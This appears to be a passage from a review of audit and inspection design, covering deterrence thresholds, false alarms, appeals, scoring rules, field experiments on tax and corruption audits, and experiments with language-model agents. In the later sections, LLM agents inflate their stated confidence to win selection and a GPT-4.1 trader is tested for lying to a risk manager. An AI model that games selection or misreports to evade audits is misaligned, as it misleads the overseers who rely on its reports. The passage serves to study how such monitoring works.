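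von Stengel also extended the game to a sender who plans several violations with different rewards. For example, someone stealing nuclear material might gain most from the last theft, which provides enough for a bomb. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the receiver's best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the sender has planned or already committed. With one inspection over three periods, a sender planning two equally valuable violations violates in the first period with probability 5/12 instead of 1/4, but the receiver still inspects with probability 1/4. The receiver can therefore use the same schedule without knowing what happened in the periods it didn't inspect. von Stengel looked for an intuitive reason for this and found none better than the algebra. Ferguson and Melolidakis also let their smuggler act more than once, but in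 their model the inspector learns after every period whether any smuggling took place.

A receiver who can wait until all the reports are in can draw the whole sample then, and doesn't need to save audits for later reports. But any false reports go unchecked in the meantime, and some of the harm they cause may be irreversible.

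## Audits that make mistakes

The audits discussed so far sometimes miss lies but rarely condemn an honest report. Real auditors make both kinds of mistake. A developer might rerun a coding agent's tests with a different version of a library, see a failure and wrongly conclude that the agent lied. Such mistakes hurt honest senders and also weaken deterrence by making honesty less rewarding.

### The threshold with false alarms

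Suppose an honest sender has no gain to forfeit, like the coding agent when it admits that a task is unfinished. If an audit wrongly condemns it, it loses L, so honesty has an expected payoff of −qfL instead of 0. Lying still has an expected payoff of V − qd(V + L), which is no better than honesty when

q ≥ V/(dV + (d − f)L).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.20 if audits are perfect. It rises to 0.25 if audits expose only 80% of lies, and to about 0.28 if they also wrongly judge 10% of honest reports to be false. The next table shows how honest senders fare at the threshold as the penalty grows.

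| Penalty L | Audit rate needed | Honest reports condemned | Honest sender's expected loss per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 1 in 36 | 0.111 |
| 40 | 3.5% | 1 in 288 | 0.139 |
| 400 | 0.36% | 1 in 2,808 | 0.142 |

Harsher penalties reduce the number of audits needed, as Becker argued, but they slightly increase the expected loss for people who report honestly. False alarms become rarer, but each one carries a larger penalty, and the expected loss rises towards a limit of fV/(d − f), which is 0.143 here.

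That limit depends only on the gain and the ratio of d to f, so lowering it requires more accurate audits. For FaithDetector, the automatic checker of coding agents' reports, the limit is 2.4% of the gain, compared with 7.1% for the same model given only a one-line request.

If an audit condemns honest and false reports equally often, d equals f and the penalty drops out of the threshold, which becomes 1/d. No penalty can then deter lying. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for data sources that put up a deposit. In its example, a statistical test of soil-carbon readings has a 5% false-alarm rate and only a 13.7% chance of catching a source that inflates the median reading by half. With a test that weak, the limit on honest senders' losses is over half of what a liar would gain.

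False alarms also make it harder for the receiver to commit to punishing senders who fail an audit. If the audits deter all lying, every report that fails is honest. A receiver who realises this will want to forgive everyone, but senders who expect forgiveness have no reason to be honest.

### Honest senders who leave

Honest senders may choose not to take part rather than risk being wrongly punished. In Lin and Zhang's market for computing, a worker wrongly found to have cheated loses all their pending pay, just as a cheat does. If honest workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income to false alarms, the audit rate has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

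Take a worker who completes 2,000 jobs a day, with audits that expose 90% of cheating. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the market can audit anywhere between one job in 12,600 and one in 1,400. If it is 1%, the lower limit is above the upper one and no audit rate works. Holding back pay for longer doesn't help, because both limits fall in proportion. Lin and Zhang conclude that the false-alarm rate must be at most 0.9%, however large the network or the pending pay. If the market doubles its audits for safety, the limit is 0.45%. (Strictly, d should be d − f in their calculation, since honest workers risk false alarms too, but this changes 0.9% only to 0.89%.)

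With the doubled audit rate, an honest worker would lose a week's pay about once every nine years if the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, and about once every ten months if it were 1%.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti model applicants who can choose not to apply. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, faking costs nothing, and an audit that condemns an applicant takes away the acceptance and adds a penalty of 40. With the same accuracy as before, an audit rate of about 3% is enough to deter faking. Between 3% and 24%, extra audits condemn more honest applicants without deterring any more faking. Above 24%, honest applicants withdraw too. A receiver who raised the penalty from 4 to 40 but kept auditing 28% of reports would therefore drive honest applicants away.

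They also compare a firm that ignores the harm of false accusations with a planner who counts it. The firm prefers the harshest penalty and the fewest audits, while the planner prefers a moderate penalty if the harm of an accusation grows faster than the penalty. For example, if the harm grows with the square of the penalty, raising L from 4 to 40 in the table multiplies the total harm to honest senders by 12.5. With squared harm, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how much a sender gains by lying, so the planner should respond to a larger gain with more audits.

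Small risks add up when a sender faces many audits. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (2026) considers a reward for participants who stay eligible for a number of periods and never fail an audit. If the issuer audits 20% of participants each period and wrongly rejects 10% of the genuine ones it audits, about 22% of genuine participants lose the reward over 12 periods. (With a detection power of 80%, about 88% of fraudulent ones do.)

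The same arithmetic applies to AI operators who put up a deposit. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* shows that taking the whole deposit at the first offence would stop penalties from shrinking over time. But if audits cover 1% of queries and wrongly flag 1% of the honest answers they check, an honest operator should expect to lose its deposit about once every 10,000 queries, and an operator may answer that many or more.

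The receiver can pay senders to accept the risk of a mistaken penalty. In *TAO*, honest work is worthwhile if the reward covers its cost plus the false-alarm rate times the forfeited deposit, even for an operator whose every result is checked. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), a study of auctions in which a buyer tests the sellers' data, includes a small payment for the remaining risk from testing. In its simulations, lenient tests make taking part worthwhile for many more kinds of seller. With a penalty of 4, a payment of 0.11 per report would cover honest senders' losses. It wouldn't affect deterrence, because honest and dishonest senders would both receive it.

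Senders who can't leave may say less instead, as when noisy checks made it best for a language model to rate every factor 0.

### Choosing a test for each report

An auditor can often choose a check to suit the claim, such as rerunning the tests for "all tests pass" or looking at a log of opened files for "I read every file". Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study a principal who hears a report, chooses a pass-fail test for it and then acts on the result.

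Their way of comparing tests can favour one that catches fewer liars. Suppose test A fails 2% of honest senders and 80% of liars, while test B fails 10% and 81%. If an auditor uses A and also fails about 8% of those who pass, chosen at random, the auditor will fail 10% of honest senders, the same as with B, but 81.6% of liars. An auditor with test A can therefore do at least as well as one with test B. When honest senders pass one test more often than another, the two can be compared by dividing the liars' pass rate by the honest senders' pass rate. A lower ratio is better, and it is 0.204 for A and 0.211 for B.

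Some tests can't be ranked this way. A test that fails 10% of honest senders and 80% of liars needs an audit rate of 28% in the earlier example, and honest senders lose 0.11. A test that fails 2% of honest senders and 50% of liars needs an audit rate of 41%, but honest senders lose only 0.03. Which test is better depends on whether audits or false alarms matter more.

If each report has a test that is at least as good as every other by this comparison, the principal can always use that test, whatever the principal's goal. Otherwise, the principal may have to choose between tests at random, because different tests may catch different liars.

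A sender can also fail a test on purpose. Ball and Kattwinkel borrow the example of a good pianist, who can play badly, but a bad pianist can't play well. A test can therefore reserve a benefit for good pianists, but it can't reserve one for bad pianists, because good pianists could play badly to get it.

Imperfect tests are useful even when the only punishment is refusing the sale. In a simple version of Ball and Kattwinkel's sales model, students would pay up to 60 for a product and everyone else would pay up to 100. The seller charges students 60, checks everyone who claims to be one and refuses to sell to those who fail. Suppose students always pass and the check exposes 80% of false claims. A non-student who poses as a student then has a 20% chance of paying 60 for something worth 100 to them, an average gain of 8. The seller can therefore charge non-students 92, since buying honestly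 at that price also gains them 8. The seller could charge them only 60 without a check, and 100 with a perfect one.

Ball and Kattwinkel note that if punishments could be arbitrarily severe, an imperfect check would be almost as good as a perfect one. In their sales model, an honest buyer always passes, but when honest senders sometimes fail, they still lose about fV/(d − f) however severe the punishment is.

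### Scoring reports when checks are noisy

When a report is a number, even a careful audit may not match an honest report exactly. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, give the example of a home exam that students mark themselves. The teacher can call some students back for a supervised exam, but a student whose true level is 0.6 won't score exactly 0.6 on it. If the teacher punished everyone who scored below their report, many honest students would suffer.

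A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives an honest report the highest expected score, even when the check is noisy. If a student reports x and scores s in the supervised exam, one such rule gives a grade of 2sx − x². A student whose average score is t then has an expected grade of

2tx − x² = t² − (x − t)²,

which is highest when x = t.

Students whom the teacher doesn't audit are difficult to grade, because exaggerating raises their grade if they receive the level they reported. Meir and colleagues prove that if the teacher applies this rule only to audited students and gives the others their reported level plus a constant, the teacher has to audit everyone to keep reports honest.

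Their solution is to make the whole scheme a proper scoring rule on average, counting both audited and unaudited outcomes. In the simplest version, a student who reports x faces an audit with probability x. The grade is x + 1/4 without an audit and 2s − 3/4 after one, so the expected grade is

(1 − x)(x + 1/4) + x(2t − 3/4) = 1/4 + 2tx − x².

The table shows the choices of a student whose true level is 0.6.

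| Reported level | Chance of audit | Grade without an audit | Average grade after an audit | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 100% | None | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A higher report raises the grade a student gets if not audited, but makes an audit more likely. On average, honest students never get a grade below their true level. An individual student may still be unlucky. The honest student here gets either 0.85 or about 0.45, depending on the draw.

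If students' levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher audits half of them and grades are 0.083 too high on average. Another scheme from the same family audits a third of the students and reduces the average error to 0.048, but the lowest possible grade falls from −0.75 to about −3.85. Meir and colleagues conjecture that if grades can't be negative, no scheme can do better than a mixture of auditing everyone and giving everyone full marks. Accurate audits would make the problem much easier. Auditing 20% of students would then keep the average error below 5% without any negative grades, if levels were distributed like American SAT scores.

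### Rare audits and large payments

The receiver can also keep reports truthful by auditing each report with the same probability q, multiplying the payment for audited reports by 1/q, and paying nothing for the rest. The average payment is the same as if the receiver audited everything, so a risk-neutral sender has the same reason to be honest at any audit rate.

Single payments, however, swing widely. If every report deserves 1 point and the receiver audits a tenth of them, a sender gets 10 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. In general, if F is the payment under full audits, its variance under scaled payments is

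E[F²]/q − (E[F])²,

where E means the average.

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used scaled payments in teams of six language-model agents. Each agent reported how likely its contribution was to be relevant, and a coordinator selected the two with the highest reports. When selection was the only reward, agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the agents that should have missed the cutoff, 95.8% reported high enough confidence to pass it. Adding a proper scoring rule reduced that share to 51.6%. The rule's penalty is too small near the cutoff, where an agent that exaggerates by 0.1 loses only 0.01 points but can gain the whole benefit of selection.

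The audited pivot scoring mechanism adds two corrections to the scoring rule. It subtracts the benefit of selection from an agent's payment, and it charges each selected agent for the value lost by displacing others. In another experiment, agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. Under the full mechanism, 0.8% wrongly passed the cutoff, compared with 75.3% under the scoring rule alone.

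The mechanism depends on knowing the benefit of selection accurately. In simulations where a program chose the most profitable reports, a 5% error in the estimated benefit reduced the share of correct selections from 100% to 46.5%.

To measure how much payments vary, Zhou and colleagues held the reports fixed and simulated audits at rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100%. At 10%, the variance was 15.4 times its full-audit level in a web-search task and 30.1 times in a database-diagnosis task. No agent was audited in about 53% of rounds at that rate, as expected with six agents (0.9<sup>6</sup> is 0.53). At 5%, the figure would be 74%. Because the reports were fixed, these results measure the risk in the payments but don't test whether agents would stay honest at such low audit rates.

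A sender with many reports can average out some of this risk. If 200 reports each deserve 1 point and each has an independent 10% chance of an audit, the sender's total averages 200 with a standard deviation of about 42. If the receiver instead audits exactly 20 of the 200, drawn at random, the total is always 200. If the reports differ in quality, the total still depends partly on which ones are drawn.

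Scaled penalties can also exceed what the sender has to lose. A penalty of 4 becomes 40 at an audit rate of 10% and 80 at 5%.

### Second audits and appeals

A second audit can spare most of the honest senders whom a single audit would wrongly condemn. Suppose again that a lie gains 1, the penalty is 4, and each audit exposes 80% of lies and condemns 10% of honest reports. If the receiver punishes only when two audits both find a lie, and their errors are independent, the share of audited lies punished falls to 64% and the share of audited honest reports punished falls to 1%.

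Appeals can work even better if the sender must put down a deposit, returned only if the appeal succeeds, because this can discourage liars from appealing. With a deposit of 2, an honest sender will still appeal, since the chance of avoiding the penalty is 90%. A liar won't find it worthwhile, with only a 20% chance of recovering 5 points and an 80% chance of losing the deposit.

Lin and Zhang suggest appeals, human review, and letting an auditor abstain when unsure. For the table, we assume that abstaining lowers detection power to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 2%. In the third column, we include second audits and assume that everyone is honest.

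| Procedure | Reports audited | Total audits per 100 reports | Honest sender's expected loss per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 28% | 28 | 0.111 |
| Abstain when unsure | 34% | 34 | 0.027 |
| Automatic second audit | 32% | 35 | 0.013 |
| Appeal with a deposit of 2 | 25% | 28 | 0.015 |

The appeal reduces honest senders' losses by more than 80% without increasing the total number of audits. It works less well if honest senders can't afford the deposit or don't know they are likely to win.

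A larger panel can lower both error rates. In *EigenAI*, a few randomly chosen operators rerun some of the work as a light audit, but a penalty requires a formal challenge, in which a committee reruns the work and at least two thirds must agree. If nine reviewers had the accuracy assumed above and made independent errors, requiring six votes would raise detection power from 80% to 91% and cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to less than one in 10,000. However, *EigenAI* shares the forfeited deposit among the challengers and the committee, which could tempt them to condemn honest work.

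These improvements depend on the checks making different mistakes. Honest runs of the same AI model can give different results on different hardware, so an auditor may wrongly flag an honest report, and a second auditor with the same hardware may repeat the mistake. If half of all false alarms always recurred in the second audit, it would cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5.5%, rather than to the 1% expected if the mistakes were independent. The second auditor should therefore use a different method, or at least a different machine.

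## What experiments with people found

In the models, senders weigh the chance of an audit before they report. Researchers have tested this assumption on taxpayers, village officials, mayors and factories, usually by choosing at random who faces more audits. Without random selection, audits can look as if they cause cheating, because authorities normally audit the people they suspect.

A warning that an audit is coming can affect honesty by changing what the sender expects. Having been audited can also affect honesty, since it may change the sender's view of how often audits happen or how much auditors find.

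### A certain audit in Indonesian villages

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. Such projects normally faced about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the villages won funding but before they began to build, officials in 283 of them learned that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at a public meeting.

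To estimate how much money had gone missing, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost in honest construction, then compared the estimated cost of each village's road with the village's accounts.

| Spending | Missing in villages with the usual 4% chance | Missing in villages with a certain audit | Difference in percentage points (standard error) |
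|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 (4.4) |
| Road and related works, such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% | −9.1 (4.3) |

The standard error measures roughly how far an estimate might be from the truth by chance, and researchers usually want an effect to be about twice its standard error. Both effects are close to that. When Olken compared only villages in the same district and at the same stage of the programme, the first estimate fell to 4.8 points (standard error 3.1) and the second hardly changed.

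The threat of an audit, rather than the visit itself, seems to have reduced missing spending. Auditors visited some villages during construction and others only after the engineers had finished measuring, and missing spending did not differ between the two groups.

About a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, partly because the audits produced little proof of theft. The auditors found faults in 90% of the villages, but mostly faults of procedure, such as improper tendering. Prosecutions were also rare, so officials mainly risked embarrassment, having to return the money, or losing an election. In the threshold formula, q was 1 but d and L were low. If an audit yields usable proof only 30% of the time, even a certain audit deters theft only when the penalty is at least 2.3 times the gain. Olken also found that the audits had the most effect where the village head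 faced re-election within two years. In those villages, missing spending fell to about 6%.

In Olken's villages, a higher chance of audit reduced the amount of missing money across the whole range, from the most honest villages to the least. Risk-neutral senders would instead switch from full cheating to none at the threshold. The result is closer to the behaviour of Allingham and Sandmo's cautious taxpayer, although villages with different thresholds could produce the same pattern.

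### Letters that announce an audit

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to say that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file, and might review earlier years if it found irregularities. Coleman (1996), in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*, compared the change in the recipients' income and tax since the previous year with the change among about 3,400 taxpayers who received no letter. Standard errors are in brackets.

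| Taxpayers | Extra income reported | Extra state tax paid |
|---|---|---|
| Income up to $100,000, as sampled | $1,131 (517) | $87 (36) |
| The same group, weighted to match the population | $573 (374) | $41 (24) |
| Income over $100,000 | −$1,945 (29,964) | −$288 (2,482) |

The increases in the first row are about 6%. The weighted figures are less certain, but a more precise measure, the tax still due when people filed, rose by $51 (18). People who had more opportunity to cheat responded most strongly. In the lower two income groups, those who had business or farm income and made estimated tax payments during the year paid $186 more, an increase of almost 10%, while everyone else paid $36 more.

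High earners' incomes varied so much from year to year that the averages show almost nothing about the letter's effect. A test based on ranks, which extreme cases affect less, suggested that the letter slightly reduced the income they reported. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, propose that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation, which would give them a reason to start with a low figure. Not all high earners reacted this way, since 21% of those who received the letter declared extra items such as interest on other states' bonds, compared with 13% of those who didn't.

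A letter can also do more than change how likely people think an audit is. Minnesota sent another 20,000 taxpayers a message that most people pay their taxes honestly, which also had a modest positive effect. Coleman suggests that some recipients may have read it as a hint of an audit. To test whether any official letter would have an effect, the department sent 600 people only a list of helpline numbers. It found no clear response, but the group was too small to settle the question.

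Denmark's tax agency ran a much larger experiment, in which it assigned both audits and warnings at random. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues describe the experiment, which covered over 40,000 taxpayers, in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (2011). The agency thoroughly audited half of the taxpayers without warning and did not audit the other half. A year later, it told some employees in each half by letter that it would certainly audit them, and told others that it would audit half of their group. The rest received no letter.

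Danish tax returns arrive already filled in with figures from employers and banks, so Kleven and colleagues looked at the changes taxpayers made. The letters made people more likely to adjust their income upwards. They also seemed to prompt some downward adjustments, but that effect was weaker and mostly not statistically significant.

A warning can deter corruption even when an audit is not certain. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) describes an experiment in Brazil that Zamboni and Litschig analysed. In May 2009, the federal audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, drawn at random, a year later. This raised their chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing processes that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Indonesia, raising the chance of an audit by 96 percentage points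 cut missing spending by about 30%. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the first increases in audit probability may deter more than later ones.

### After an audit

In Denmark, people the tax agency had audited reported more income the following year, and nearly all of the increase was in self-reported income. They may have come to expect more audits or learned that auditors find more than they had thought.

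Under Brazil's regular audit programme, the audit office has drawn municipalities in public lotteries since 2003 and sent each a team of 10 to 15 auditors for one to two weeks. By 2015, it had audited 1,949 municipalities, many of them more than once. Avis and colleagues compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with those that had been audited before. Both groups had faced the same chance of being drawn, so only their past experience of audits differed. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities with a previous audit.

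Mayors did not know how many lotteries there would be, so being audited once could reasonably make another audit seem more likely. News of audits elsewhere had a similar effect. In municipalities with local media, each additional neighbouring municipality that the office audited reduced corruption by 7.5%.

Avis and colleagues found no support for the idea that audits had merely taught mayors to hide corruption better. An audit increased the chance of later legal action by 20%, and in their model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption. However, a version of the model in which mayors learn about the consequences of an audit, rather than its likelihood, gives very similar results. The experiment therefore shows that experience of an audit matters, but not exactly which belief it changes.

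The effect may not last if officials can predict the next audit. Bobonis, Camara Fuertes and Schwabe (2015), reviewed by Avis and colleagues, found that audit reports published just before elections in Puerto Rico briefly reduced corruption, but the reduction faded in later rounds. Brazil's mayors could not predict their audits in the same way.

### When compliance falls after an audit

An audit can also make people less honest. Researchers call a drop in compliance just after an audit the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed that no shell would land in the same place twice. There are at least four possible explanations:

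- People may wrongly believe that a random audit is less likely to select someone it has just selected.
- They may rightly believe it, if the auditor has few audits left or rarely returns to the same person.
- They may want to win back what the audit cost them.
- They may have learned that audits miss a lot.

Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, used a laboratory experiment to study how later compliance depends on an audit's effectiveness, meaning the share of undeclared income it uncovers. Effective audits raised later compliance, and ineffective ones lowered it.

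That result is hard to explain by a belief that a second audit is unlikely soon after the first, since this belief should reduce compliance after either kind of audit. It is also hard to explain by a wish to recover losses, because effective audits cost cheats more and should therefore lead to more cheating afterwards. Relatively compliant participants also responded most strongly to audits, although they had the least to win back. The other explanations may still contribute, but these results best fit the explanation that participants learned how effective the audits were.

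This could happen even if the audit also makes another one seem more likely. Suppose the gain from a lie is 1 and the penalty is 4, so qd must be at least 0.2 to deter lying. A taxpayer who believes that q is 0.25 and d is 0.9 expects a qd of about 0.23 and stays honest. If an audit then misses most of what they hid on an earlier return, they might raise their estimate of q to 0.3 but lower their estimate of d to 0.5. Their expected qd falls to 0.15, and lying looks worthwhile. A superficial audit can therefore be worse than none, because it shows the taxpayer that audits can miss more than they had thought. The audits in Denmark and Brazil were thorough, which may be why reporting improved after them.

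### Why there is less cheating than the theory predicts

Tax offices audit few people and impose fairly modest fines, so the standard theory predicts a lot of evasion. A 1998 survey by Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, which Kleven and colleagues quote, concluded that the theory "greatly over-predicts noncompliance". Many researchers have used guilt, patriotism or social norms to explain why people evade less than predicted. Sandmo noted that taxpayers who overestimate the audit rate would also evade less.

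Kleven and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for much of it, that the audit rate is the wrong measure of the chance of being caught. When an employer reports someone's wages to the tax office, a computer can check them against that person's return without an audit. The chance of detecting a hidden wage may then be close to 1 even if the office audits only one return in a hundred. Their audits found that people hid well under 1% of the income that third parties had reported, but more than a third of the income that no third party had reported. Age, sex and similar characteristics explained little by comparison. Most people had few opportunities to cheat successfully, because third parties reported nearly all of their income.

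People still reported much of the income that nobody else did. Some of that may be honesty for its own sake, but a purely selfish taxpayer might also report part of it if hiding more makes detection more likely. Let F be the fine for each unit of evaded tax, and let ε be the percentage by which the probability of detection rises when the hidden amount increases by 1%. In Kleven and colleagues' model, a risk-neutral taxpayer hides income up to the point where

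qd(1 + F)(1 + ε) = 1.

The ε term appears because hiding one more unit of income raises the risk to all the income already hidden. If the fine equals the evaded tax (F = 1) and the probability of detection doesn't depend on the amount hidden, qd has to reach 50% to deter evasion. With the same fine and an ε of 4, the taxpayer stops hiding more once qd reaches 10%. Selective audits can therefore discourage large evasion at a much lower average audit rate, provided that larger lies look more suspicious.

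Laboratory experiments fit this account. In a typical one, students receive an income, decide how much to report, and face a known risk of an audit and a fine. Kleven and colleagues' review of such experiments found that higher audit probabilities, heavier penalties and past audits consistently increased compliance. But when experimenters set audit rates and penalties at realistic levels, these had little deterrent effect, and participants evaded more than real taxpayers do. The experiments Kleven and colleagues knew of left out employers and banks, so participants could hide any of their income.

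### Certainty and severity

An article in Tax Notes cites a 2019 review of tax studies, which found that the risk of an audit deters more than the size of the penalty. In Becker's model this would mean that offenders like risk, but even risk-neutral people respond this way if an audit also takes back the gain V. The expected cost of getting caught is then qd(V + L). Raising the audit rate q by 10% raises the whole cost by 10%, while raising the penalty L by 10% raises only the penalty part. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 5, a 10% higher audit rate adds three times as much deterrence as a 10% higher penalty. If the penalty is 40, it adds only 1.25 times as much.

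Using a model of corruption among Brazil's mayors, Avis and colleagues estimated that raising the legal penalties by 10% would reduce corruption by about 9.8%. Raising the probability of an audit by 10% would reduce it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors, who cannot stand again. This difference makes sense if an audit can also make a first-term mayor lose the next election. These figures come from simulations, and no experiment has varied both the penalties and the probability of an audit in the same municipalities.

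Heavier penalties may also have no effect without audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky. Higher wages, which give an official more to lose, reduced corruption there only when an audit was reasonably likely.

None of these field studies tests Tsebelis's claim that heavier penalties are useless because inspectors respond by inspecting less. The audit offices in Indonesia, Minnesota and Denmark announced their audits in advance, and Brazil's followed a lottery, so they did not cancel audits when they found fewer offenders. The results are therefore evidence about audits that the receiver has committed to.

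### Cheating that moves elsewhere

Olken's auditors examined accounts and construction, but not who the villages hired. A survey of 3,386 households suggests that some officials took advantage of this. About 30% of households had a member who worked on the road for pay. The threat of an audit raised the chance of a paid job by 8 percentage points more for relatives of village officials than for other households (standard error 3.4), and by 14 points more for relatives of the project's head (6.0).

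Olken regards the pattern of hiring under audits as suggestive evidence that favouritism partly replaced theft. Officials worried about an audit might have hired relatives simply because they wanted workers they could trust. But the audits did not significantly increase the hiring of other well-connected villagers, whom officials might also have trusted. Relatives were also more likely than similar workers to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

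Olken also tried a different kind of oversight, in which project staff distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%. Missing wages fell by between 14 and 22 percentage points, depending on the method of analysis, but missing spending on materials did not fall. Materials made up most of the cost, so total missing spending hardly changed. Villagers had a personal reason to check that they had been paid, while a better road would benefit everyone whether or not they checked. Theft may also have moved from wages to materials, particularly in villages that expected an audit, but most of the evidence for this was too weak to rule out chance.

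### Checking the auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. A factory could choose its own auditor, which gave the auditor a reason to please it. The factory might pay as little as $200 to $300, often less than it would cost to take the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, half of which joined a reformed audit system. The system assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, with a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of the work. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a few weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

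Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than very low ones would have. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two systems, so the improvement seems to come from the auditors' incentives rather than the selection of more honest auditors.

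The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every factory in the reformed half received all the parts together. Non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The repeated checks alone might have achieved less if factories could still have dismissed an auditor who reported the truth.

Six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed half. The reform did not raise the fines for pollution, but factories could presumably tell that the regulator would receive more reliable reports. In the terms of the model, honest auditors had increased d. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, as one would expect, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

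## What experiments with language-model agents found

Researchers can describe an audit and its penalties in a language model's instructions, much as a tax office does in a letter, or they can apply the penalties during training, which changes the model itself. Most of the experiments below use descriptions, and nearly all use models much less capable than today's best.

### A trader and a risk manager

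*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* describes an experiment with two copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One copy plays a trader seeking approval for a trade, and the other plays a risk manager who approves or rejects it. In each episode, a program sets the trader's true intention (to hedge a risk or to speculate), how risky the trade is, and the limits it must respect. The risk manager sees only the proposed trade and what the trader reports.

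A report contains four claims in fixed fields and a short explanation. The claims state the trader's intention, whether the risk is within its limit, whether the exposure to price changes is within bounds, and how confident the trader is. With probability q, the risk manager audits the report by checking b of the four claims, drawn at random, against the truth. The checks are always accurate. The trader gains V from an approved trade and loses L if an audit exposes a violation.

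Under its acceptance rule, the risk manager approves trades that pass an audit and rejects those that fail. It approves an unaudited trade only if either the four claims are present and in order or the trade's figures are comfortably within the limits.

In a second arrangement, the trader submits the trade with no claims. Each setting covers 1,000 episodes, 200 on each of five random seeds. About half the episodes are ambiguous, meaning the trade respects the limits but comes within 8% of them. The table gives the two agents' average combined payoff in ambiguous episodes, with V = 1, L = 2 and all four claims checked.

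| Audit intensity q | Payoff with claims | Payoff without claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 1.58 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.54 | −0.07 |

With claims, the trader won approval for more than 96% of ambiguous trades at every audit rate. Without them, it won approval for about 9% when there were no audits and for none when every trade was audited.

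The benefit is large, but it isn't evidence about lying. Every ambiguous trade was within the limits, so a risk manager who approved all of them without reading them would have made no mistakes. The silent trader did badly because the acceptance rule rejects trades without claims. More audits made its results worse because an audit with no claim to check is inconclusive, which also leads to rejection.

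### Did the audits deter lying?

The paper's second set of results holds q at 0.3 and varies the payoffs or the number of claims checked.

| Setting | Audits that failed | Approved trades that broke a limit | Ambiguous trades approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 1, L = 2 | 20% | 0.2% | 97% |
| V = 2, L = 1 | 20% | 0.4% | 99% |
| V = 1, L = 4 | 17% | 0.0% | 96% |
| One claim checked | 0% | 0.6% | 99% |
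| Two claims checked | 22% | 1.2% | 98% |
| Four claims checked | 26% | 1.0% | 98% |

Bad approvals were rare throughout. The paper attributes this to deterrence, suggesting that the chance of a random check on a single claim was enough to keep the whole report truthful.

The payoffs don't support this explanation. Full checks at q = 0.3 reach the deterrence threshold only in the third row, so a trader who cares about payoffs should lie in the first two. In the first row, where V = 1 and L = 2, a lie about a bad trade has an expected payoff of 0.1 under full checks. If an audit checks only one claim in four, the chance of catching a single false claim falls to 0.3 × 1/4 = 7.5%, and the expected payoff of the lie rises to about 0.78. If one trade in five broke a limit and the trader lied about every one of those, about 15% of approved trades would be bad even with full checks, but the highest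 figure in the table is 1.2%.

With V = 1 and L = 2, bad approvals also stayed below 1% when q, the chance of an audit, was 0, so audits can't explain the low rate.

A likelier explanation is that GPT-4.1 mostly reported truthfully and the acceptance rule blocked the bad trades it reported. An audit in this experiment fails if a checked claim shows a broken limit, even if the claim is true. A trader that admitted exceeding a limit would therefore fail an audit, and the acceptance rule would presumably reject the same trade without one. Audits were random, so the unaudited reports must have had about as many problems as the audited ones. Rejection by the acceptance rule would explain how a fifth of audits could fail while hardly any bad trades got through in the 70% of episodes with no audit.

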